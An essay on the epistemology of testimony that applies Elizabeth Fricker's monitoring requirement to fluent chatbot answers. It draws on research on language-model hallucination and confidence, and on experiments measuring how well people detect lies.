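# Local reductionism and monitoring for signs of error in fluent AI text

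## Testimony, trust and how a language model answers

The epistemology of testimony studies when people may believe what others tell them. According to local reductionism, a hearer needs ordinary evidence that this speaker is trustworthy about this statement, but not evidence that people in general tell the truth. Elizabeth Fricker defended this view in *Against Gullibility* (1994) and added that a hearer should stay alert for signs of insincerity or incompetence. Many people now put factual questions to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and it is not obvious what such signs would look like in a chatbot's even, grammatical prose.

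Suppose a reader wants the title and year of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation in computer science. She asks a colleague in the field, who pauses, says it was something on machine learning, guesses 2001, and suggests she look it up. She then asks a chatbot the same question, and it replies in one tidy sentence with a title in quotation marks, a year and a university.

The colleague is invented, but the chatbot's reply is based on a real case. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) report putting the question to three chatbots in May 2025. None of the chatbots searched the web, and all three got both the title and the year wrong. ChatGPT gave the title as "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" and the year as 2002, at Carnegie Mellon University. DeepSeek's chatbot gave a different title and placed the degree at Harvard in 2005,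 and Meta's Llama model gave a third title and placed it at MIT in 2007.

The colleague's pause gives the reader a reason to check. The chatbot's sentence has no pause, which could mean that the answer is sound or that the chatbot gives sound and unsound answers in the same prose. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, worry that users mistake polish for reliability, which leads to overreliance, meaning that they accept or act on a wrong AI answer. The case therefore raises the questions, for Fricker's view, of whether a reader can watch a language model for signs of error as she would watch a person, and what she may believe if she can't.

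### What justifies believing what one is told

Philosophers use "testimony" to mean telling someone something, in speech or writing, as a way for them to come to believe it. It need not happen in court, according to a piece in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine. Fricker includes every serious assertion aimed at communication, whatever its subject, so both a textbook paragraph and a stranger's remark about the time count. Hardly anyone doubts that people learn this way. Gelfert (2018), in *Testimony*, quotes the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume on how common and necessary the practice is, and says the dispute is about how and when people learn from what others tell them.

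Fricker asks what entitles a hearer to move from "this speaker asserted that P" to believing P. The hearer might infer P from what she has observed and remembers. Philosophers who say she must do this are called reductionists, because they reduce the justification for believing testimony to perception, memory and inference. Their opponents hold that hearers have a special right to believe what they are told without such evidence.

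Global reductionism requires the hearer to have evidence that testimony in general is reliable. The reader would reason that her colleague said 2001, that people mostly say true things, and that 2001 is therefore probably right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* gives the standard objection. A hearer may need Bill's reports to check Alice's, and Carly's to check Bill's, so she ends up either relying on Alice again or looking for new informants without end.

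Local reductionism requires the reader to have evidence only about the particular speaker and statement, for instance that a colleague has been right about the field's history before. Fricker concedes that nobody could establish the reliability of all testimony without relying on some testimony, but she denies that anybody has to establish it.

The presumptive right is the claimed right to trust any speaker, without evidence or assessment, unless one is aware of a reason not to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the idea to Thomas Reid, who held that people are naturally disposed to tell the truth and to believe what they hear. Fricker rejects the presumptive right as "an epistemic charter for the gullible and undiscriminating".

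Fricker rejects the global demand because the generalisation "most assertions are true" is neither enough nor necessary to justify believing a particular assertion. Even in a community of truth-tellers, the circumstances of one assertion can make it doubtful. And a man who is notoriously inaccurate about most things can still be believed about what he had for breakfast. Because reliability varies so much with the subject and the speaker's position, Fricker calls testimony a "rag-bag category" and looks for evidence in the particular case.

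Defenders of the presumptive right cite a traveller in an unfamiliar country who asks a passer-by for directions. She seems justified in following them, although she knows next to nothing about him or about local habits of honesty. They also cite a three-year-old, who seems justified in believing her parents although she has had little chance to check their record. Reductionists reply that believing an anonymous blogger's post on an arbitrary website looks careless, even when the reader has no particular reason to doubt it.

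In the dissertation case, both camps would treat the colleague's hesitation as a reason for caution, but they would disagree about the chatbot. If the presumptive right extends to chatbots at all, the reader may believe the tidy sentence unless she knows something against it, such as that chatbots sometimes invent titles. A local reductionist would ask what evidence she has in its favour.

Whether the right could extend that far depends partly on whether a chatbot's answer is testimony, which philosophers dispute. On Fricker's definition, testimony comes from another person who has acquired a belief and passes it on. She sets aside the hearer who treats speakers as barometers, looking for correlations between their noises and the state of the world without regarding them as agents. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) argues that present language models cannot make assertions,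 but adds that this does not affect the dispute over reductionism, which is about what must be true of hearers. Magnus (2025), in *On trusting chatbots*, denies that chatbots have beliefs in the usual sense, yet finds their output more like testimony than like any other familiar source of belief, because the user faces a claim from a source she has no relationship with and will end up believing it or not. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) takes a practical approach and applies theories of testimony to these systems without crediting them with beliefs or intentions. On any of these views, the reader still has to decide whether to believe the sentence in front of her.

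### How a language model produces an answer

A language model is a probability distribution over sequences of tokens, as *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) defines it, where a token is a word or some other short string of characters. In use, the model extends a text one token at a time. It takes in the question and whatever part of the reply it has already generated, and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A formula called the softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. With f(i) as the score of token i, its probability is

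p(i) = exp(f(i)) / Σ exp(f(j)),

where the sum runs over all the candidate tokens. Suppose the reply has got as far as "completed in", and only three continuations have scores high enough to matter: 2 for "2002", 1 for "2001" and 0 for "2007". The formula gives them probabilities of about 67, 24 and 9 percent. The program selects one, either the likeliest or by a weighted random draw, adds it to the text and repeats the procedure for the next token.

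The scores depend on the model's parameters, the very large set of numbers that developers adjust in training. In the first stage, pretraining, the model processes a huge collection of text, and the training procedure repeatedly adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Kalai and colleagues think false answers arise from fitting a model to the distribution of text, even when the text contains no falsehoods. They think it is a mistake to blame the word-by-word method, since human speakers also produce one word at a time.

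Their argument depends on the difference between facts that follow a pattern and facts that do not. A model can learn spelling well because its patterns recur throughout the training text, but a person's birthday can't be worked out from anything else. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, then on this analysis a pretrained model can be expected to state false birthdays in at least 20 percent of cases. Dissertation titles seem similar, since their format is common throughout academic writing but a given title may appear in only a few places. A model could therefore have many examples of the format but very few that give the correct title.

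Pretraining produces a model that continues text, which is not quite the same as answering questions helpfully. Developers therefore train it further, partly through preference training, which adjusts the model towards answers that human raters prefer, or are predicted to prefer. In the common version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare answers to the same question and pick the better one. Developers train a second model to predict the raters' choices, then adjust the language model so that its answers get higher predicted ratings. Some developers have an AI system make the comparisons. Another method, direct preference optimization, adjusts the language model directly on the compared pairs, without a second model. Raters can prefer an answer for its manner as well as its content, and Magnus notes that developers use human feedback to nudge tone along with quality.

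### The probability of an answer and the certainty of its wording

In the worked example, "2002" had a probability of 67 percent, but the reader sees only "completed in 2002" and would have seen the same words had the probability been 99 percent. The model could have generated "probably 2002", but "probably" is itself a token with its own score, and the selection procedure doesn't guarantee that it appears when the probability of the year is low. The same is true of a numerical statement of confidence. *ConfTuner* (2025) describes models that end an answer with a phrase such as "Confidence: 80%", where the "80" is another token, drawn from a distribution over the possible confidence values.

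Internal confidence is the probability a model assigns to an answer. Verbal confidence is the certainty that the answer's wording conveys, and an unhedged statement conveys much certainty. Neither is the same as the chance that the answer is true.

Measuring a model's internal confidence takes some care, because the model can word the same answer in many ways ("in 2002", "he finished in 2002"), which spreads the answer's probability across all of them. One way around this is to ask the model the same question repeatedly and see how far the answers agree. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) does this by comparing each claim in a reply with other replies sampled from the model. Kalai and colleagues asked a DeepSeek model three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong,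 since his birthday is in autumn. Someone who asked only once would have seen a definite date and missed the disagreement.

Verbal confidence can also be expressed as a number. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) has a language model score how confident a sentence's tone is from 0 to 100, with instructions to ignore outside knowledge of the subject. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* uses an earlier meta-analysis of the probabilities people attach to 35 common expressions, from "impossible" to "definite".

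### Cues and how much they are worth

A cue is an observable feature of an utterance or its delivery that a hearer takes as a sign of truth or error. Hesitation is a cue, and so is a command of physicists' vocabulary if a reader takes it to show that the writer knows some physics. A cue is useful as evidence to the extent that it accompanies true and false statements at different rates, which can be calculated from an invented record of 100 answers from the colleague.

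| | True answers | False answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| He hesitated | 8 | 14 | 22 |
| He did not hesitate | 72 | 6 | 78 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

He hesitated over 22 of the 100 answers. The base rate is the share of a source's statements that are true, regardless of any cue, and here it is 80 percent. The likelihood ratio of a cue is the rate at which it occurs with true statements divided by the rate at which it occurs with false ones. He hesitated over 10 percent of his true answers and 70 percent of his false ones, so the likelihood ratio of hesitation is 10/70, or one seventh.

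By Bayes' rule, the odds that a statement is true once the hearer has noticed the cue equal the odds beforehand multiplied by the likelihood ratio. The base rate gives odds of 4 to 1. Multiplying by one seventh gives 4 to 7, a probability of about 36 percent, which matches the 8 true answers among the 22 hesitant ones. An answer without hesitation has a likelihood ratio of 90/30, or 3, which raises the probability to about 92 percent.

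Now imagine a chatbot that is also right 80 times in 100 but sounds equally sure whether its answer is true or false. The likelihood ratio is then 1, and attending to the tone leaves the reader's confidence at 80 percent. How closely real chatbots match this is an empirical question. The same kind of ratio can describe a hearer's acceptance. Someone who believes 90 percent of the true statements she meets and 60 percent of the false ones has a ratio of 1.5.

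Calibration is agreement between stated or internal confidence and the actual rate of correct answers. If a source says "80 percent sure" on 100 occasions and is right on 80 of them, it is well calibrated at that level. (Magnus instead uses the word for testing a source on matters one already knows.) *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes calibration from the relation between wording and internal probability. It treats whether the two rise and fall together and whether they are close in size as separate questions. If a model says 90 percent when its internal figure is 60, and 95 percent when that figure is 70, the two rise together but are far apart.

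A well-calibrated cue can still be uninformative. The imagined chatbot could attach "80 percent sure" to every answer and be perfectly calibrated, but the reader could not tell which 20 percent of the answers were wrong. A boastful colleague might say 99 percent when he is right nine times in ten, and 90 percent when he is right half the time. He is badly calibrated, but the reader can still use his figures to decide which answers to check first.

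## What Fricker asks a hearer to monitor

In *Against Gullibility*, Fricker argues that hearers are justified in believing a speaker only if they are alert to signs of a lie or a mistake. A hearer who would miss such signs is not justified, even when there are none to miss. Fricker reaches this requirement by examining an argument for the presumptive right.

### The argument for a right to trust

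The argument she opposes has four steps:

1. People can gain knowledge from testimony, and often do.
2. A hearer cannot, in general, get independent confirmation that a given speaker is trustworthy.
3. So people gain knowledge from testimony only if hearers have a presumptive right to trust speakers.
4. So hearers have that right.

Fricker calls the second step the Negative Claim. She associates both it and the presumptive right with the Nyaya school of classical Indian philosophy and the philosopher C. A. J. Coady. She accepts the first step, because she thinks any account of testimony has to preserve the common-sense view that people learn from it, but she attacks the second. If hearers can sometimes confirm that a speaker is trustworthy, people could gain knowledge from testimony without any special right to trust.

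Some other argument might still establish the right. Philosophers have tried, for instance, to derive it from the nature of language, arguing that nobody could share a language without a general disposition to trust. Fricker thinks these attempts fail, but she leaves them for another occasion and calls the essay one half of a refutation.

She also has a direct reason for doubting the right. Speakers lie and make honest mistakes, and on some subjects they do so often. She says that if a significant percentage of things of one kind lack some property, one shouldn't infer that a particular thing has it merely because it is of that kind. So one shouldn't infer that a statement is true merely because somebody asserted it. A defender could reply that the right isn't an inference from how often people tell the truth, and Fricker herself carefully distinguishes the two. So Fricker's objection will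 mainly persuade those who already think that a right to believe should depend on how often such beliefs turn out true.

In answer to the Negative Claim, Fricker claims only that a hearer can, on a particular occasion, have or obtain enough independent evidence that this speaker is trustworthy with respect to this utterance. She doesn't claim that such evidence is always available, and she holds that without it the hearer may not simply believe the speaker.

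### Trustworthiness for a single utterance

Suppose Ruth asks a man at a bus stop for the time. He looks at his wrist and says it is twenty past four. Ruth knows that he said so, but she would have to know something else about him to conclude that it is twenty past four. Fricker uses "trustworthiness" for the weakest property of a speaker that, together with the fact that he said something, lets a hearer conclude that it is true. Fricker wants the weakest one because a more demanding property would be harder to confirm, which would make the Negative Claim look more plausible than it should.

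Her definition has two parts. Take a speaker who asserts some statement P by making a particular utterance. He is trustworthy with respect to that utterance exactly when

(i) the utterance is sincere, and

(ii) the speaker is competent about P on that occasion, meaning that P would be true if he were to assert it sincerely then.

An utterance is sincere if the speaker believes what he knowingly asserts. Part (i) applies only to the utterance he actually makes. Fricker considers a version on which any assertion of P by this speaker on this occasion would have to be sincere, but rejects it as needlessly strong. Ruth might know that the man often lies and still be able to tell from his tone and manner that he is sincere this time.

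Competence, by contrast, depends on what would happen in slightly different circumstances. Suppose the man's watch stopped at twenty past four yesterday, and Ruth happens to ask him the time at twenty past four today. His answer is true, but he would have given the same answer five minutes later, when it would have been false. He is sincere and correct but not competent, so he isn't trustworthy in Fricker's sense.

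Part (ii) can't be simplified to the conditional of elementary logic, on which "if he says it is twenty past four, then it is twenty past four" is true unless he says so and is wrong. Ruth could deduce the time from this conditional and the fact that he said so. But the conditional is also true whenever it is twenty past four, whatever the man is like. If Ruth could see the station clock, she would know that the conditional is true without having learned anything about him. She would already have the time from the clock, and his answer would add nothing.

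Fricker therefore requires trustworthiness to be epistemically independent of the statement. Knowing that P is true and that the man asserted it must not be enough for Ruth to establish that he is trustworthy. His trustworthiness has to be a fact about him, such as his honesty or eyesight, or about his circumstances, such as the state of his watch. Ruth may still use his track record. If she has checked other things he told her and found them correct, she has evidence about him that doesn't presuppose the statement she is now deciding whether to believe.

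The independence condition is useful when a statement conflicts with other evidence. If the man had said it was midnight while the sun was shining, Ruth would have both the evidence of the sky and whatever reasons she already had to trust or distrust him. Fricker wants to keep these separate, so she doesn't count a statement's incredibility as evidence against the speaker's trustworthiness. In terms of Bayes' rule, the sunshine would affect the odds before he speaks, and his trustworthiness would affect the likelihood ratio by which his answer changes those odds.

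### A small theory of the speaker

Sincerity and competence are facts about a person's mind and his relation to his surroundings, so Fricker thinks a hearer has to assess them as she would any other psychological facts. The hearer builds a small psychological theory that explains why the speaker said what he said. Ruth has already begun this when she takes the man's words as an answer to her question, since she is treating them as something he did on purpose. Her theory needs to add only that he wanted to help, looked at his watch, and reported what it showed. If that is why he spoke, and the watch is working properly, his answer is likely to be right.

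The need for an explanation is most obvious when something has gone wrong. Fricker imagines a reliable informant who suddenly claims to have seen flying saucers. She may have gone mad, she may be joking, somebody may have played an elaborate trick on her, or she may really have seen them. A hearer who can't decide whether to believe her is hesitating between these explanations.

This is also why Fricker prefers an explanation of the utterance to a record of past accuracy, although she accepts both as evidence. From a record, the hearer learns that the speaker has been right, but she may not learn why, or whether the reason still applies. Fricker mentions Bertrand Russell's chicken, which has learned to expect food from its keeper and is unprepared for the day the keeper kills it. She remarks that the chicken would have been less surprised if it had interpreted its keeper.

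Fricker's later chapter, *Inference to the Best Explanation and the Receipt of Testimony*, describes the procedure as inference to the best explanation, in which one accepts the hypothesis that would best explain what one has observed. The hearer accepts a statement only if, according to her small theory, the speaker is expressing knowledge. A social norm of asserting only what one knows makes this explanation easier to reach.

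### Monitoring as a disposition

Fricker asks Ruth to evaluate the man throughout their exchange, though not to vet him as a security service might. Ruth is to do this partly by using relevant background knowledge and partly by monitoring him for signs of untrustworthiness. As Fricker defines it, monitoring means that the hearer would register such signs, and respond appropriately, if there were any.

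Ruth can therefore be monitoring even if she finds nothing wrong. Two hearers could form the same true belief from the same honest man, even if only one of them would have noticed had he answered without looking at his watch. Herbert (2025), in *Testimonial monitoring and the redundancy challenge*, illustrates this with Polyanna, a character he takes from the philosopher Sanford Goldberg. Polyanna never considers that a speaker might be insincere or incompetent. She believes something she is told and has no good reason to doubt, but she would have believed it even if she had such a reason. On Fricker's view, Polyanna doesn't gain knowledge, because she isn't monitoring. Herbert contrasts this with Tyler Burge's view that people are entitled by default to accept what others tell them, so monitoring is unnecessary.

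Most monitoring happens without conscious attention. Ruth might dislike the look of the man and be unable to say why. This is a difficulty for Fricker, who also holds that a person with a justified belief must be able to defend it. Her solution is to require less of the defence. The hearer needn't list the cues she responded to, but she must be able to say something like "he seemed perfectly normal" and know that she can tell about that kind of thing. The defence is only as good as that ability, and whether people have it is a question for psychologists.

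### Default positions

If Ruth finds nothing wrong with the man, she may take him to be sincere. Fricker devotes a good part of the essay to distinguishing this default position from the presumptive right, which it can resemble. Under the presumptive right, a hearer needn't assess the speaker or look for reasons to doubt him. A default position is a rule for what a hearer should conclude when she is already assessing the speaker and finds no sign against him.

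Fricker argues for the distinction by considering progressively weaker versions of the presumptive right. The right might lapse only when the hearer has strong evidence against the speaker or, more cautiously, when anything raises a question about him. A still weaker version also requires the hearer to look out for such things. But a hearer who must keep a constant lookout is already assessing the speaker, so the right no longer excuses her from doing so. Fricker concludes that a presumptive right with a duty of alertness isn't really a presumptive right.

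If Ruth is reading her phone while the man answers, she doesn't see that he never looked at his watch. She isn't aware of any reason for doubt, so a defender of the presumptive right can allow her to believe him, but Fricker can't, because Ruth wouldn't have noticed a reason for doubt if there was one.

Some philosophers dispute that a monitoring requirement is incompatible with a right to trust. Goldberg and Henderson (2006) examined how the two relate in *Monitoring and anti-reductionism in the epistemology of testimony*, and Fricker replied in the same issue of the journal. She later reported Goldberg's view that a filter operating below the level of belief preserves a form of anti-reductionism, and said she didn't wish to argue over the label.

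Fricker thinks a hearer is entitled to the default because, in fact, nearly all utterances that seem sincere are sincere, and normal people are nearly always right about certain everyday subjects. An opponent might say that these facts couldn't have been otherwise, because interpreting somebody as a speaker with beliefs already involves treating her as mostly sincere and mostly right. Fricker grants that some such principles may govern an ideal interpretation based on all the evidence about a person. But she denies that they apply to a hearer who has known a stranger for only a minute, and she thinks that even if they did, they would rule out only very high rates of falsehood. The default positions therefore hold only in a community where people are in fact usually sincere and usually right about everyday things. Elsewhere people might still talk and believe each other, but they would gain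 much less knowledge from it.

This dependence on frequencies exposes monitoring to an objection. If most of what people say is true, a hearer who accepts everything will also end up with mostly true beliefs. Herbert argues that monitoring is then unnecessary for reliability, so anyone who requires it must give another reason. Fricker has one in *Against Gullibility*, where she holds that a justified believer must be able to defend her belief. A hearer who accepts everything couldn't defend hers by saying that the speaker had seemed normal. Herbert's objection is therefore a bigger problem for philosophers who value monitoring only because it makes beliefs reliable.

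### Why honest error is harder to detect

Fricker thinks that watching a speaker is more useful for judging sincerity than competence. Few people are expert at deception, she says, so insincerity very often shows in a speaker's manner, where an attentive hearer can detect it. A speaker who is honestly mistaken has nothing to hide, so a man who doesn't know his watch is ten minutes slow will read the time from it as calmly as if it were right. Honest error, in Fricker's words, "is not so readily detectable", and to judge competence a hearer will typically need to know something already about the speaker's abilities and failings.

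Fricker lets a hearer assume by default that a speaker is competent on a limited range of subjects, those on which people are, according to common sense, nearly always right. These include perceptions of familiar things in one's surroundings, memories of very recent events in one's own life, and basic facts about oneself, such as one's name and place of work. Without this default, it would be hard to learn even the time from a stranger. Fricker leaves the exact limits of the range open. On all other subjects, a hearer is justified in believing a speaker only if she has specific knowledge of his relevant abilities and circumstances.

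Reading a watch seems close enough to everyday perception to fall within the range. Ruth was attentive as the man answered, and nothing in his manner or circumstances suggests a lie or a faulty watch. She may therefore take him to be sincere and competent, and believe that it is twenty past four, although she knows nothing else about him.

Now suppose Ruth mentions that her daughter has a fever, and the man says, in the same friendly tone, that she should give the girl ten millilitres of a certain syrup. He still seems sincere, and Ruth may still assume that he is. But people are often wrong about drug doses, so she can't assume by default that he is competent on this subject, and the absence of any sign of error doesn't change that. Ruth isn't justified in believing him, even if the dose is correct and she has monitored him perfectly.

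Ruth would need evidence that he is in a position to know. It would help to learn that he is a pharmacist. She would also want to be sure that he knows the girl's weight and the strength of the syrup, because even a competent pharmacist can give the wrong dose without those facts. She could learn some of this by asking him, and she might be able to accept his answers by default, since where someone works is a basic fact about themselves. Provided she remains alert, she could then believe him when he says he is a pharmacist, and use this as evidence of his competence about medicines.

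The dose also matters more than the time, since a mistake about the time might make Ruth miss a bus, while a mistake about the dose could harm her daughter. Fricker notes that people are less ready to accept a statement without checking the speaker's credentials when much depends on its truth, and says a fuller account would include the consequences of error. But the absence of a default doesn't depend on the stakes. If the man had told Ruth the date of a minor medieval battle, little would have depended on it, but she would still have needed some reason to think he knew, because people are often wrong about such dates too.

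### The effective filter

A hearer can monitor conscientiously and still be easy to deceive, because some false statements show no signs of being false. In *Unreliable Testimony* (2016), Fricker examines a requirement that would exclude such a hearer from knowledge. It comes from reliabilism, the family of theories on which knowledge depends on how reliable a person's method of forming beliefs is. Under this requirement, a true belief counts as knowledge only if the person might not easily have formed a similar but false belief by the same method. "Might easily" has its everyday sense, as when someone who reaches her seat at the opera just as the doors close might easily have missed the first act.

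People lie and make mistakes, so in normal surroundings a hearer might easily meet with false testimony. The requirement therefore implies that to gain knowledge from any testimony there, she must have an effective filter, a capacity to detect and block all the false testimony she might easily encounter. The hearer in the earlier example, who believed 60 percent of the false statements she met, has no such filter. Suspending judgement is enough to block a statement, so the hearer needn't work out that it is false. Someone who believed nothing she was told would also satisfy the requirement, though Fricker notes that she wouldn't learn much.

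Monitoring differs from having an effective filter against false statements. It requires a hearer to respond to whatever signs there are, and a practised liar may give none. A hearer who believes him may have done everything that *Against Gullibility* requires, even though her filter has failed. Conversely, a hearer who trusts everyone blindly has an effective filter, in a trivial sense, if she lives among people so honest and careful that she could not easily encounter a false statement.

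Whether a filter works therefore depends on the surroundings as well as on the hearer. Fricker draws a comparison with a birdwatcher who can recognise the robins in her garden but goes on holiday to a place that also has "bobbins", an invented species that looks almost the same. Her eyesight is as good as before, but she can no longer identify a robin by looking. Similarly, a teenager called Ella has friends who seldom lie and are visibly embarrassed when they do, so she can tell when they are lying. When her family moves to a city where many of her classmates lie regularly and well, the same skill is no longer enough. For this reason, Fricker doubts that laboratory studies of lie detection show how well people filter testimony in everyday life.

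She also points out that a filter can use much more than a speaker's manner. A hearer may know that this kind of person is generally truthful on this kind of subject, or that this speaker has a motive to lie. People judge competence by its social trappings, as when they believe a man in oily overalls holding a spanner about what is wrong with their car. Fricker defends this as a sensible strategy in a reasonably well-ordered society, where most people who look like mechanics are mechanics, although it will not expose an incompetent one. Ruth would use the same strategy if she believed a woman in a white coat behind a pharmacy counter.

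### Fricker's doubts about the filter

Fricker then questions whether knowledge depends on this requirement. In her example, Maud often works late and tells her husband, Cyril, so when she comes home. She has recently begun an affair, and on some evenings she says she was working when she was with her lover. She lies very well, and Cyril has years of evidence that she is honest. Fricker's intuition is that when Maud really has been working, Cyril knows it from what she tells him, even though he has no effective filter, since she might easily have lied and he would have believed her.

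Fricker compares Cyril to someone who needs a prescription and reaches the chemist in time only because it happens to be the day for late closing. That person might easily have failed to get the medicine, but has it. Similarly, Maud knew where she had been and told Cyril, so he now knows it too, however easily things might have gone otherwise. Fricker's intuition is different when the speaker has no knowledge to pass on. If Maud had merely guessed correctly and reported her guess as fact, Cyril would have a true belief but not knowledge.

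To accommodate these cases, Fricker suggests a theory she calls Approved-List Reliabilism. On this theory, people have an informal list of ways of getting knowledge, such as perception, memory and testimony. They include these because they regard them as generally reliable. Someone gains knowledge when one of these ways works normally and gives her a true belief, even in unusually bad surroundings where it might easily have misled her. Fricker puts this forward tentatively. She thinks intuitions about knowledge shift from case to case, and she doesn't claim to have settled whether knowledge requires reliability in the actual surroundings.

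A hearer must still believe responsibly. Cyril does, because he has good positive evidence of Maud's honesty and would lose his entitlement if he learned of the affair. Fricker says her argument does not change the dispute over whether a hearer needs positive reasons or only sensitivity to reasons for doubt. She wonders, without deciding, whether even that sensitivity is too much to ask of someone who hears the truth from an honest and competent speaker. But she still thinks a hearer is better off with a filter that would work in many different surroundings, as Ella discovered when she changed schools.

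## How well people detect lies, and what that does to the requirement

On Fricker's view, a hearer can defend her belief in a stranger's word by saying that he seemed perfectly normal. This defence is good only if liars tend to seem abnormal and she can tell when they do. Psychologists have run hundreds of experiments on whether people can detect lies, and the average participant does barely better than chance. Several philosophers have used this result to argue against the requirement to monitor.

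### Testing whether people can spot a lie

Most people think liars give themselves away. Graham's *Deception detection research* describes a survey in which the psychologist Charles Bond and an international team asked 4,840 people in 75 countries how they can tell when someone is lying. About 64 percent answered that liars look away, and 28 percent mentioned nervousness. Fewer than 1 percent mentioned a motive to lie. Fricker seems to share the common view, since her examples of signs include a hesitant voice and an insincere-seeming smile.

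In the usual experiment, researchers record volunteers, often students, telling truths and lies. The volunteers might describe a film, give opinions about paintings, or deny taking part in a staged crime. Normally half of the statements are lies. Other people then watch, hear or read the statements and judge whether each one is a lie, knowing that some are but not how many. A judge who guessed at random would be right about half the time, and so would one who called every statement true.

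Bond and DePaulo (2006) combined 206 studies, with 6,651 messages and 24,483 judges, and found that people tell lies from truths with about 54 percent accuracy on average. Earlier reviews had put the figure at about 57 percent, and Michaelian (2010), in *In defence of gullibility*, uses that higher figure to be generous to Fricker.

Judges detected lies about as well in written messages as in video, and police officers did about as well as students. Average accuracy was 53.3 percent when speakers had a special incentive to be believed and 53.4 percent when they had none. An earlier review of 2,972 judges found no correlation between a judge's confidence and accuracy.

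Timothy Levine, a communication researcher, thinks a few people lie so badly that everyone catches them, while judges can only guess about the rest. Grodniewicz's *Effective filtering* repeats Levine's comparison with a test on which the candidate knows about a tenth of the answers. She would get those right, guess half of the others correctly, and score about 55 percent.

### Why a speaker's manner is a poor guide

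People do badly at detecting lies partly because they look for the wrong cues. According to a 2003 review by DePaulo and colleagues, looking away has nothing to do with lying. Michaelian lists some cues that do seem genuine: liars tend to speak at a higher pitch, give fewer details and move their hands less. Graham follows Levine's later and more sceptical reading of the research, which leaves only higher pitch and wider pupils as likely cues.

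Even pitch and pupil size, which do differ between liars and honest speakers, are too weak as cues to be much use in a single conversation. Graham points out that men are on average taller than women, but someone who knows only that one of two people is taller can't conclude that the taller one is a man. The differences in pitch and pupil size are much smaller than the difference in height between the sexes. This may be why training people to use the right cues brings moderate gains at best.

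Levine found that judges respond to a speaker's whole demeanour more than to any single cue. Confident, friendly and engaged speakers seem honest, and tense or hesitant ones seem dishonest, whether or not they are telling the truth. Judges were highly accurate when Levine selected recordings of speakers whose demeanour matched their honesty, and very inaccurate when he selected speakers whose demeanour was misleading.

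One might object that these are not real lies. Fricker says that a student whom researchers pay to misdescribe her feelings about a film falls short of someone who deceives in bad faith, for her own gain, and fears discovery. Levine designed an experiment that largely meets this objection. He told students they were in a federally funded study of teamwork, and gave each a partner who secretly worked for him. The two could win money for correct answers in a trivia quiz. Partway through, someone came in with news of an emergency and the quizmaster ran out, leaving the answers in a folder. The partner then suggested looking at them.

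Afterwards another researcher asked each student on camera whether they had cheated. In the first version, 30 of 126 students had cheated, and 18 of those denied it. Levine showed a selection of the recordings to 127 judges, who believed 56 percent of the honest denials and 47 percent of the false ones. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.2, so a judge's belief in a denial was only slight evidence that it was true.

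### Monitoring compared with blind trust

Michaelian uses the experiments to compare two ways of responding to what people say. A monitoring hearer looks for signs of dishonesty and believes the speaker if she finds none. A blindly trusting hearer believes every speaker unless she already has evidence against him. Michaelian counts any attempt to detect dishonesty as monitoring, whereas Fricker reserves the word for a hearer who would notice the signs if there were any. Michaelian assumes both hearers judge competence the same way, from what they already know, so they differ only in how they judge honesty.

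The reliability of a hearer's beliefs depends on how often speakers are honest when she judges them to be honest. An overall accuracy of 54 or 57 percent doesn't show which hearer does better, because it also counts lies correctly rejected, and a hearer forms no belief from a statement she rejects.

To calculate this, Michaelian starts from a model by Hee-Sun Park and Levine. On average, experiments have found that hearers judge honest speakers to be honest with probability 0.779, and dishonest speakers to be honest with probability 0.651. Let b be the base rate, here the share of statements that are honest. A fraction 0.779 × b of all statements are then honest ones that the hearer accepts, and a fraction 0.651 × (1 − b) are dishonest ones that she accepts. The probability that a speaker is honest, given that she judges him honest, is

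0.779b / (0.779b + 0.651(1 − b)).

With a base rate of 0.5, as in most experiments, this is 0.3895 / (0.3895 + 0.3255), or about 0.54. With a base rate of 0.9, it is 0.7011 / (0.7011 + 0.0651), or about 0.915. The blindly trusting hearer accepts everything, so her figure is the base rate itself, 0.5 in the one case and 0.9 in the other. Here is how the two would deal with 1,000 statements of which 900 are honest:

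| | Monitoring | Blind trust |
|---|---|---|
| Honest statements accepted | 701 | 900 |
| Dishonest statements accepted | 65 | 100 |
| Honest statements rejected | 199 | 0 |
| Dishonest statements rejected | 35 | 0 |
| Share of accepted statements that are honest | 91.5% | 90% |

A hearer who monitors avoids 35 lies but also rejects 199 honest statements. She accepts 77.9% of honest statements and 65.1% of lies, a likelihood ratio of about 1.2, which is similar to the ratio in Levine's cheating experiment. Michaelian concludes that monitoring and blind trust are almost equally reliable, and adds that blind trust might even be the better policy because it gives the hearer more true beliefs.

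That last point depends on how serious a mistake would be. Someone about to lend a stranger her savings might give up 199 truths to avoid 35 lies, but someone asking the way to the station would not.

The model also assumes the two probabilities stay the same whatever the base rate. Both come from experiments in which people knew they would hear lies, and hearers in ordinary conversation are probably less suspicious. If so, these hearers accept more statements, both true and false, and are closer to blind trust than the table suggests. In a partial test of the model that Herbert describes, Levine and colleagues edited recordings of two students so that 25, 50 or 75 percent of the statements were honest. Accuracy rose with the share of honest statements, as the model predicts.

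Nobody knows the base rate of lies. In a diary study by DePaulo and colleagues, 77 students each recorded about two lies a day, or roughly one for every three social interactions, and 70 other adults each recorded about one a day, or roughly one for every five. Since an interaction usually contains many statements, the share of statements that are lies should be lower. Later researchers found that such averages hide large differences between people, because most hardly ever lie and a few lie a great deal.

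Michaelian allows that if most speakers are honest, both hearers' beliefs are justified, because they come from a process that usually yields true beliefs. But he thinks knowledge also requires sensitivity, meaning that the hearer would not have held the belief if it had been false. Someone who would believe a liar about two times in three doesn't usually meet this condition. He therefore agrees with Fricker that a hearer needs evidence of the speaker's honesty, but denies that monitoring gives her enough.

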